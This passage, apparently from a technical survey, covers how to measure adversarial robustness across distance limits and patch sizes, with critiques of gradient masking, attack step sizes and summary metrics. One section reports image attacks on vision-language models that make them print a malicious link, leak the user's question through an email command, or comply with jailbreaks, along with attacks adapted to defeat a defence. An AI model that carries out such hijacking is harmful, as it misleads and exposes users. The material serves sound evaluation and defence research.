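A fixed model's true robustness cannot rise with the budget, so Carlini and colleagues advise testers to check that attack success rises at each larger limit. They also expect accuracy to fall to chance once the limit is large enough. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and any label for it is right for only one class. No defence can then exceed 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 or 0.1% on ImageNet, so a curve above that level at 0.5 overstates robustness.

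Other checks compare attacks at the same budget. An attack that takes many small steps should find more errors than one that takes a single step, and an attack that uses gradients should find more than one that doesn't.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because averages can hide an attack's failures. Suppose a gradient attack breaks 60 of 100 images and a random search breaks 50. These averages look normal, since the gradient attack is expected to break more. But if 15 of the 50 are images that the gradient attack missed, the model's robust accuracy is at most 25%, not the 40% measured with the gradient attack alone, and the gradient attack needs fixing.

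A curve can pass these checks and still be wrong. An attack that always uses only half of its limit produces a smooth curve that falls to zero, but at twice the correct distance. Carlini and colleagues warn that there are probably completely ineffective defences that satisfy their whole checklist.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence removes the useful gradient an attack relies on but leaves the nearby errors in place. A larger limit then barely helps the attack, because the search still lacks a useful direction, and the measured curve stays nearly flat.

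Training at one distance limit can leave the curve flat up to that limit, so a flat stretch isn't always a mistake. But a flat curve over a long range would mean that hardly any images have their nearest error in that range. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks lose accuracy steadily, so a new defence that loses almost none across a span of 10/255 deserves suspicion.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences without proofs from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the three forms this effect takes.

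- Shattered gradients come from an operation whose gradient is missing or wrong, such as rounding each pixel value. The attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients come from a defence that randomly alters the network or the image, so that each run gives a different gradient. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients often come from a defence that runs a network repeatedly on its own output. If each of 50 passes halves the gradient, almost nothing is left at the end. The attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of a new variable, so that the gradient no longer passes through the loop.

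The 2018 paper also listed five signs of masking: one-step attacks succeed more often than longer ones, black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, attacks with no distance limit still fail on some images, random search finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss, and raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the five signs don't cover every case, and that defences which inject random noise often appear robust because of masking.

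### A step size that stays fixed

PGD can produce a flat curve even when the gradient is perfect. The linear classifier from earlier has a score of 0.9 on its example image and fails at about 7.5/255. Suppose a tester attacks it with seven steps and no random start, using a step size of either a fixed 1/255 or a quarter of the distance limit.

| ℓ∞ limit | Largest change, step of 1/255 | Score left | Largest change, step of ε/4 | Score left |
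|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4/255 | 0.42 | 4/255 | 0.42 |
| 8/255 | 7/255 | 0.06 | 8/255 | −0.06 |
| 16/255 | 7/255 | 0.06 | 16/255 | −1.03 |
| 32/255 | 7/255 | 0.06 | 32/255 | −2.96 |

Seven steps of 1/255 can't move any value by more than 7/255, so the attack fails on the image at every limit. The mistake would show in a sweep that continued to 0.5 but not in one that stopped at 8/255. A random start doesn't help here, because at a limit of 16/255 it moves many values the wrong way at first, and after seven steps the average change in the harmful direction is only 6.2/255.

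An attack can also fall short of the edge even when its steps add up to enough distance, because in a deep network the gradient's sign can change from step to step. Forty steps of ε/10 cover 4ε if the sign stays the same, but they typically end up only about 0.6ε from the start if it flips at random.

An attack generally needs more steps when the limit is larger and fewer when each step is longer. According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks at 8/255 with a step of 1/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although some cases have needed a million. To check whether an attack has enough steps, they double the number and see whether it succeeds more often. In the example, doubling from seven steps to fourteen would break the image at 8/255 and show that seven were too few.

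### Too few steps for a small mask

A sweep over mask sizes can also mislead at the other end of the range. In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) attacked InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, allowing changes only in a central region. Their mask size is the share of pixels the attacker may change. They ran PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.02 (about 5/255) and stopped each attack after 250 steps.

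| Mask size | PGD success | Average steps, relative to the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 75% | 100% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 84% | 4.9 |
| 25% | 36% | 23.6 |

Attacks were capped at 250 steps, so the average attack on the whole image must have taken about ten or fewer. A limit of 40 steps at every mask size would therefore be plenty for attacks on the whole image but far too low for attacks on a quarter of it. The model would look more robust to small masks than it is, and the curve would fall too steeply as the mask grew.

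Some of the drop from 100% to 36% is surely real, because an attacker with fewer pixels has fewer options, but the experiment doesn't show how much is due to this and how much to the shortage of steps. The step size of 0.01 may also have been too coarse. Without a random start, it allows only five possible offsets for each pixel value, from −0.02 to +0.02, and a finer search might have found a combination that worked. The Carlini-Wagner attack still succeeded on 72% of images with the smallest mask, but it penalises large changes instead of forbidding them, so it wasn't under the same limit.

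The study is small, with 50 images and one model, and one of its numbers is hard to explain. The spread between the highest and lowest values in PGD's noise grew by 289% from the largest mask to the smallest. One step of 0.01 already produces a spread of 0.02, and the limit caps it at 0.04, so the spread should at most have doubled. Perhaps the code didn't enforce the limit. It is still plausible that smaller masks need more steps, but the factor of 23.6 shouldn't be applied to other tests, least of all to ordinary patches, where the attacker can set each pixel to any value.

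### Attacks that ignore the defence

*DRIFT* puts one of four small filters, chosen at random, in front of an unchanged classifier. Training pushes the filters' gradients in different directions, so that an attack on one filter works poorly on the others. The gentle curve described earlier comes from an attacker who knows the classifier but not the filters. A second sweep on the same classifier, a vision transformer, uses an attacker who knows about the filters and at each step averages the gradient over 5, 10 or 20 random runs.

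| ℓ∞ limit | Attack ignores the filters | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | – | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 76.1% | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 74.7% | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 68.3% | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

Between 2/255 and 8/255, robust accuracy falls by 8 points under the attack that ignores the filters and by 42 points under the strongest attack. Both curves fall steadily, so both pass the check that attack success rises with the budget. Averaging over 20 runs instead of 5 lowers accuracy by 6 points at 1/255 and by 19 points at 8/255, so an attacker who uses too few runs gets a curve that is too high and too flat.

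Even 20 runs are not enough. At 8/255, the first doubling lowered accuracy by 12.7 points and the second by 6.3. If each further doubling lowered it by half as much as the one before, accuracy would end up near 12%. The main results in *DRIFT* use five runs at 4/255 and give this classifier 56.7%, 18 points higher than its accuracy against 20 runs. The five-run figure at 1/255 is higher than the classifier's reported clean accuracy of 80.5%. Chance differences between runs or test samples could explain that, but the attack clearly has very little effect at that limit.

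The paper's other adaptive attack uses the same averaging but calculates the gradient as if the filters left the image unchanged. This approximation helps against operations that have no gradient. The filters have one, so here it only discards information, and accuracy under PGD at 4/255 was higher, at 64.2%.

*DRIFT* includes a test meant to rule out masking. The test compares the calculated gradient with the measured change in loss along random directions, and the paper reports typical mismatches of 0.005 to 0.008. The median gradient has a length of 1.67. If the images have the usual 224 by 224 pixels, and so 150,528 values, the slope along a random direction is only about 0.004. The mismatch is as large as the slope, so the test provides little evidence that the gradients are accurate. The improvement with more runs is better evidence, because it shows that the gradients contain a usable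 direction once the attacker averages out the noise.

### A larger patch that did worse

A curve that moves the wrong way is easier to spot. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) defend vision-language models against images that hijack their answers. Their defence, Gradient Token Masking, blanks out the 5% of image pieces that most affect the model's internal state. One set of attacks is designed to make the model print a fixed string, such as an advert with a malicious link, and another to make it leak the user's question through an email command. Each attack image has to work with many different questions. The table gives attack success without the defence, then with it.

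| Patch | Fixed string | Leaked question |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, 80 pixels | 100% / 0% | 98.2% / 0% |
| Stationary, 100 pixels | 100% / 0% | 97.3% / 0% |
| Moving, 320 pixels | 48.2% / 13.6% | 0% / 0% |
| Moving, 400 pixels | 9.1% / 2.7% | 41.8% / 1.8% |

Without a defence, the moving patch made the model print the fixed string 48% of the time at 320 pixels and only 9% at 400. Nesting doesn't strictly rule out this drop, because a moving patch can't leave the pixels beneath it unchanged. But the attacker could place the 320-pixel design in the middle of the larger patch and paint the border grey. The border would hide more of the picture, which should hardly matter when the attacker wants the same string whatever the picture shows.

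The leaked-question results also suggest that the problem lies in the optimisation. The larger patch did much better on those questions, so 400 pixels is evidently enough to control the model. All the percentages are multiples of 1/110, which suggests 110 test questions, and a fall from 53 successes to 10 is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. But if each result comes from a single optimised image, luck in the optimisation could easily explain the fall. Repeating the optimisation from several starting points would show how much the results vary.

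The defence stopped about 70% of the successful fixed-string attacks at both patch sizes. Success under the defence still fell from 13.6% with the smaller patch to 2.7% with the larger one, because the undefended attack succeeded less often with the larger patch. Read alone, the defended results could wrongly suggest that the defence works better against larger patches. The result for leaked questions at 320 pixels is no evidence about the defence, because that attack never worked even without it. The table is good evidence that blanking a few pieces of the image disrupts these particular attacks, but it is no evidence of how the defence's protection changes with patch size.

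The study's sweep over distance limits has a similar fault. Without a defence, jailbreak attacks, which try to make a model comply with harmful requests, succeeded 78.2% of the time at a limit of 16 (on the 0 to 255 scale), 82.7% at 32 and 68.2% at 64. Nesting does apply here, since an attacker with a limit of 64 could submit the image made for 32. A stronger attack, a version of APGD, reached 97% at 32, so the result at 64 is probably at least 29 points too low.

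With the defence running, attack success stayed below 1% at all three limits. Zhang and colleagues then adapted the attack to the defence by blanking the most influential pieces at every optimisation step, so the attack had to find an image that worked without them. Success rose to 19.1% at a limit of 32 and 31.8% at 64. The first curve stayed flat near zero because the earlier attacks ignored the defence. The true figure at 64 may be even higher, because the basic attack underperformed there.

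They also tried replacing the blanking with a smooth approximation, but the attack's loss barely fell in 10,000 steps. They attribute this to conflicting gradients, but a stalled optimisation is a reason to repair the attack and shouldn't count in the defence's favour.

### Black-box attacks

A white-box attacker can calculate the model's gradients. Without that access, a black-box attacker builds the attack on a substitute model, called a surrogate, learns from the target's outputs over repeated queries, or does both. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on two versions of the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, one undefended and one adversarially trained. LGV uses only a surrogate, while BASES and TREMBA combine surrogates with queries. An attack counted as successful if it changed the model's label.

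| Attack | Undefended, 4/255 | Adversarially trained, 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 90.1% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 15.2% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 13.8% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 32.7% |

Measured with LGV or BASES alone, the adversarially trained model still keeps its label on about 85% of images at 16/255. Its true robustness must be lower, because AutoAttack, with white-box access, already succeeded on 43.8% of images at 4/255. LGV therefore found at most about a third of the errors that exist at 16/255.

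The step size explains little of this. Djilani and colleagues ran LGV with ten steps of 2/255 at every limit, which allows a total change of 20/255, just enough to cover the largest limit. But using five times as many steps raised success at 16/255 only from 15.2% to 16.4%.

The choice of surrogate matters more than the distance limit. Against Swin-L, a much stronger defended model, an attack called GHOST succeeded 0.5% of the time at 4/255 with an ordinary surrogate. The success rate rose to 3.6% when the limit was quadrupled, and to 8.2% when the limit stayed at 4/255 but the surrogate was adversarially trained. An ordinary surrogate's gradients point in directions that adversarial training already defends against, so a larger limit mostly lets the attacker move further in those directions.

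Some black-box curves rise steeply with the distance limit. TREMBA's success rose ninefold between 4/255 and 16/255. Square Attack, which needs no surrogate, succeeded 16% of the time against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255, and the text of *RobustBlack* gives 79% at 16/255 with twice as many queries. The 79% figure is doubtful because the paper also gives it as Square's success against the undefended model, and states elsewhere that only TREMBA exceeds 30% at very large limits. If the figure is correct, the model's resistance to black-box attacks largely disappears at 16/255.

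These results do not suggest gradient masking, since the white-box attack beat all the black-box attacks at 4/255, as it should. A black-box curve can be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights secret and wants to know what outsiders can do with current tools. The curve is outdated as soon as someone steals the weights or finds a better surrogate.

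## How to measure and report results across a range

A tester can measure a robustness curve by running a fixed-limit attack, such as PGD or AutoAttack, separately at each limit. Alternatively, the tester can run a minimum-norm attack once on each image, record the size of the smallest perturbation that caused an error, and sort the images by that size.

### Repeating a fixed-limit attack

Testers can repeat any attack at several limits, including one they have written against a particular defence, and the method also works for patches. The drawback is that it can take many queries. In the AutoAttack runs by Scionis and colleagues, each model took about 200 queries per image, plus another 96 for every percentage point of robust accuracy, because images that survive go through all four attacks. Testing at ten limits with an average robust accuracy of 40% would therefore take about 40,000 queries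 per image.

Searching for the smallest limit at which an attack succeeds on each image takes less computation than running the attack at every limit in the range. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) used such a search to turn fixed-limit attacks into minimum-norm ones, with a cap of 2,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, APGD with this search came closer to the smallest known perturbations than any attack designed to find minimum perturbations, but it took about twice as long as the best of those attacks.

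Separate runs can also contradict each other. If PGD breaks an image at 4/255 but fails at 6/255, the tester should count the image as broken at both, because the change that broke it at 4/255 is also allowed at 6/255. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), which tests a quantum version of the attention mechanism, carries attacks over in this way and describes it as bookkeeping, not smoothing. It also keeps the raw runs. In 5 of 40 separate checks, the attack did worse at some larger limit than at a smaller one, which the corrected curve alone would have hidden.

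### How a minimum-norm attack adjusts its radius

A minimum-norm attack changes its own limit as it runs. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, start from the unaltered image and estimate how far away the decision boundary is:

new radius = ‖δ‖p + L / ‖g‖q

Here δ is the current perturbation, L is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, and g is the gradient of L, measured in the dual norm. The first estimate is exact for the linear classifier used earlier. In a deep network the estimate is approximate, so the attack takes a gradient step within the new radius and estimates again.

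Once the attack has found an error, it switches to a simpler rule, shrinking the radius by a small fraction γ after each success and enlarging it by γ after each failure. With γ at 5%, a success at 10/255 leads to a try at 9.5/255, and a failure there leads back to just under 10/255. The attack gradually reduces γ so that the radius settles close to the boundary, and it keeps the smallest perturbation that caused an error.

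Scionis and colleagues built the same idea into APGD, calling their version APGD_min. It starts from the same boundary estimate, then shrinks the radius towards the best perturbation after a success and expands it after a failure. The step size grows and shrinks with the radius, which avoids the false plateau that a fixed step can produce at large limits. At APGD's usual checkpoints, the attack halves its step and resumes from the best adversarial image so far.

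The tester then has one distance per image, which is enough to draw the whole curve. If several attacks ran, the smallest distance counts.

Minimum-norm attacks usually need less computation to produce a whole curve. However, Scionis and colleagues' collection contains only gradient-based attacks, and they warn that it does not faithfully test defences that hide or block gradients. They also leave patches to future work. A sensible compromise is to draw the curve with minimum-norm attacks and add a fixed-limit attack, adapted to the defence, at the reference budget and at the budget the designers claim. If the added attack succeeds at 8/255 on an image with a recorded distance of 9/255, the tester changes the recorded distance to 8/255.

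### Stopping early

The attack keeps the smallest perturbation found for each image, so extra queries can never raise a model's curve, and a tester can reject a weak model early. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each extending the previous one, so a tester can stop after the first and resume later.

In their example, C6 is the established model, tested in ℓ∞ with 12,000 queries, and C9 is the new model. After 4,000 queries, C9's curve is already below C6's at every limit. At 8/255, C9 scores 36.0% and C6 scores 66.7%.

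The reasoning is slightly weaker than they suggest, because C6's curve is also only an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below C9's. The 30-point gap makes that unlikely here, but with a gap of one or two points, the tester should attack the established model harder before rejecting the new one. The conclusion also applies only to ℓ∞, since C9 has the larger area under its curve in the other three norms.

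### Median distance and area under the curve

When a paper has room for only one number, Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median distance. For the five images used earlier, with distances of 0, 3, 5, 9 and 14 (in units of 1/255), the median is 5. An attacker with that limit breaks at least half of the images.

The mean is 6.2, which is also the area under the robustness curve. Each of the five images adds a strip to that area, one-fifth high and as long as the image's distance, so the strips add up to the mean. A few very robust images can therefore increase the area a lot. If the last distance were 40 instead of 14, the area would rise from 6.2 to 11.4 while the median stayed at 5.

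Some papers divide the area by the width of the range, which turns it into an average accuracy. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026), about a network that learns from a continuous stream of data, uses

AURAC = (1 / (ε_max − ε_min)) · ∫ A(ε) dε

with the integral running from ε_min = 0.05 to ε_max = 0.35. The result depends heavily on the range. The five images average 60% from 0 to 8/255 but only 39% from 0 to 16/255, so an average without its range means little.

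### The Attack and Defense Optimality Indices

The Attack Optimality Index scores an attack on a given model. Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack in their collection found for each image and call the resulting curve the frontier. If the clean accuracy is ρ₀ and the frontier reaches zero at a limit ε₀, then

AOI = (ρ₀ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ₀ε₀ − area for the frontier)

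The product ρ₀ε₀ is the area if the attack never succeeded, which is 0.8 × 14 = 11.2 in the five-image example. Suppose the frontier consists of the five distances above, while a weaker attack finds 0, 3, 6, 11 and 14. The weaker attack's area is 6.8, and its index is (11.2 − 6.8) / (11.2 − 6.2) = 88%.

The index can expose faulty software. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm, the original code for APGD scored 91%, while a version in a popular library scored 26%. The library defaulted to five random starts instead of one, so the attack ran out of queries before trying small limits. Even a score of 100% would show only that no other attack in the collection did better.

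Scionis and colleagues introduced the Defense Optimality Index, which scores a model instead. For each image, they take the largest distance among all the models, as if the most robust model could be chosen each time. These distances form the defence frontier. The index is the area under a model's own curve divided by the area under the frontier. The table shows the calculation for two invented models on the same five images.

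| Invented example | Distances (in 1/255) | Area | Index | Accuracy at 3/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 3, 5, 9, 14 | 6.2 | 79% | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 4, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 6.0 | 77% | 100% | 0% |
| Frontier | 4, 6, 6, 9, 14 | 7.8 | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The two models have nearly the same index, although B is perfect at 3/255 and useless at 8/255. Someone choosing between them would need to see the curves.

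The index also depends on which models are in the pool. Adding a third model with a distance of 10 on every image would raise the frontier's area to 10.8 and cut the scores of A and B to 57% and 56%. A and B would stay in the same order, because both areas are divided by the same number. But scores from different pools can't be compared, so Scionis and colleagues have published a fixed pool.

Even within a fixed pool, a score can rise when the attacks get stronger. C9's ℓ0 index rose from 60.8% with 4,000 queries to 64.6% with 12,000. The extra queries can't have raised its curve, so the frontier must have fallen faster than the curve did.

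### C6 against C4

On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, C6 has the highest area-based index of the 20 models, at 87.7%, and C4 is second at 83.8%. At the reference budget of 8/255, however, C4 scores 67.9% and C6 scores 66.7%, so a leaderboard at that budget would reverse their order.

C4's lead at 8/255 is only 12 images out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. C6's area is 4.7% larger, but the two indices don't show where the extra area lies. C4 keeps at least 67.9% accuracy at every limit up to 8/255, so its area is at least 5.4/255, and C6 would need an average lead of more than three points below 8/255 for all of its advantage to come from there. Otherwise, some of the advantage comes from larger limits, where more of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. On the published scores alone, neither model is clearly the better choice.

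Publishing the worst case next to an average makes the average less misleading. MultiRobustBench, a leaderboard for CIFAR-10 models facing several kinds of attack, has separate rankings for average and worst-case performance.

### A warning from certified defences

Researchers on randomised smoothing have used a similar average for years, and it has served them badly. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If that label has a share p of the copies, and p is above one half, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

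R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.64. The average certified radius is the mean of R over the test images, with zero for every image the model gets wrong. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. Noise never changes its label, so its radius on the images it gets right is limited only by the number of noisy copies the tester checks. They compare it with a classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly, on a test set with two equally common classes.

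| Noisy copies per image | Always the same answer | Sensible classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice, though the classifiers stay the same.

Easy images dominate the average radius because the radius grows fastest as p approaches 1. With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about as much to the average as raising another image's radius from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues exploited this by dropping hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, their average radius was 0.844, compared with 0.534 for ordinary training on noisy images. But their accuracy at radius zero was lower, at 42.0% compared with 51.5%. The two methods had equal accuracy at a radius of 0.5, and at a radius of 2 their method reached 20.6% compared with 6.0%. The average alone does not show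 that their method was better at large radii but worse at small ones.

Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised a model and claimed the best results to date, seven based the claim on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues want researchers to stop using the average radius and instead report certified accuracy at several radii.

The area under an attack curve has the same weakness. A CIFAR-10 classifier that always predicts "frog" is right on 10% of images at every ℓ∞ limit, so its area is 25.5/255 when measured up to the largest possible limit, 255/255. The network trained on ten-step PGD in the earlier sweep to 17/255 has an area of roughly 9/255. Stopping at 16/255 reverses the ranking, with 1.6/255 for the constant classifier and about 8/255 for the trained network. An area should therefore end at a stated limit, preferably no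 higher than the point where images stop being valid.

### A reporting template

The template below covers both kinds of budget. Most of its entries take a single line in a paper.

| Item | Distance limit | Patch size |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | With and without the defence | The same |
| Reference budget | Norm and ε | Share of the image, width in pixels, shape and permitted positions |
| Other budgets | Several smaller and several larger limits, up to the one where accuracy reaches zero | Several smaller and several larger sizes |
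| Undefended baseline | The same network without the defence, at every limit | The same, plus a random pattern of each size |
| What the defence was tuned for | Training limit and norm | Largest patch assumed, and the size of any covering masks |
| Attack settings at each budget | Attack, loss, steps, step size and restarts | The same, plus the number of positions tried |
| Sampling error | Number of images and of training runs | The same |
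| Where images stop being valid | Limit at which people no longer give the original label | Size at which the patch hides the object |

Running the same attack on an undefended network shows whether the attack works. If the undefended network also keeps 50% accuracy at some budget, a defended score of 55% at that budget is only a small improvement, and the attack may be faulty. To build this baseline, Carlini and colleagues advise removing only the parts of the defended network that are meant to provide security and keeping any other changes. For patches, testing a random pattern of the same size shows how much of the damage comes from covering part of the picture.

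Readers need to know the limit at which each model was trained, because testing at that limit favours that model. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* notes that its usual test limit is also the training limit of one of its models.

Papers that report attack success rates instead of accuracy should state which images they count. Suppose a model classifies 80% of images correctly before an untargeted attack and 40% after it. Dong and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the success rate is 50%. Cinà and colleagues also count images that were misclassified before the attack as successes, so the rate is 60%.

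Sampling a finite number of images gives a measured accuracy p a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of images. With 1,000 images, the 95% margin is at most about three points either way. This margin doesn't include differences between training runs, which can be larger. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, accuracy at a limit of 0.075 averaged 30.0% over ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so a single seed could have given 20% or 40%.

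A defense can be tested against larger patches with its setting fixed or re-tuned for each size. Results with a fixed setting show what happens to a system already in use when an attacker brings a larger patch than expected. Re-tuned results show what the method can achieve when the defender knows the size in advance. PatchCleanser's 46.1% certified accuracy against a 64-pixel patch is a re-tuned result. With masks made for a 32-pixel patch, it has no certificate against a 64-pixel one. A paper should report both results in separate rows, and should likewise separate results for networks retrained at a larger distance limit from those for networks left unchanged.

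Authors can save readers much of this work by publishing the distance for each image. Readers can then calculate the accuracy at a new limit, the median, or the area over another range without attacking the model again.

### An invented example

The table below gives made-up results on 1,000 images for a classifier tuned for an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and a square patch covering 2% of the image. The attacker may repaint one patch and change every pixel outside it by up to the distance limit. Each cell gives accuracy with the defence, then without it.

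| Largest patch | No other change | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% / 80% | 66% / 12% | 55% / 1% | 31% / 0% |
| 1% | 70% / 41% | 59% / 5% | 47% / 0% | 22% / 0% |
| 2% | 65% / 24% | 52% / 2% | 39% / 0% | 14% / 0% |
| 4%, defence unchanged | 41% / 9% | 27% / 0% | 16% / 0% | 4% / 0% |
| 4%, defence re-tuned | 58% / 9% | 44% / 0% | 31% / 0% | 9% / 0% |

The top left cell gives clean accuracy, which is four points lower with the defence. The rest of the top row is an ordinary distance-limit test. At 4/255 the undefended network is right on 1% of images, so the attack works and nearly all of the defended network's 55% accuracy is due to the defence. The first column is an ordinary patch test. With a 2% patch, the defended network is right on 65% of images and the undefended one on 24%.

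The designers tuned the defence for a distance limit of 4/255 and a patch size of 2%, and accuracy is 39% where that row and column meet. The distance attack alone lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points and the patch alone lowers it by 11. From these separate results, we would expect accuracy of at least 44% under both attacks, even if they broke entirely different images. The model therefore classifies at least 5% of the images correctly under each attack alone but not under the two together.

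If people no longer recognise 9% of the images at 8/255, readers should compare the 31% at the end of the top row with a ceiling of about 91%.

Increasing the patch's area from 2% to 4% lowers accuracy in the first column from 65% to 41% if the defence is unchanged. Re-tuning the defence for the larger patch raises accuracy to 58%. Suppose re-tuning also lowers accuracy on clean images from 76% to 72%. Losing those four points to gain 17 against a 4% patch is worthwhile only if the designers expect enough attackers to use one.
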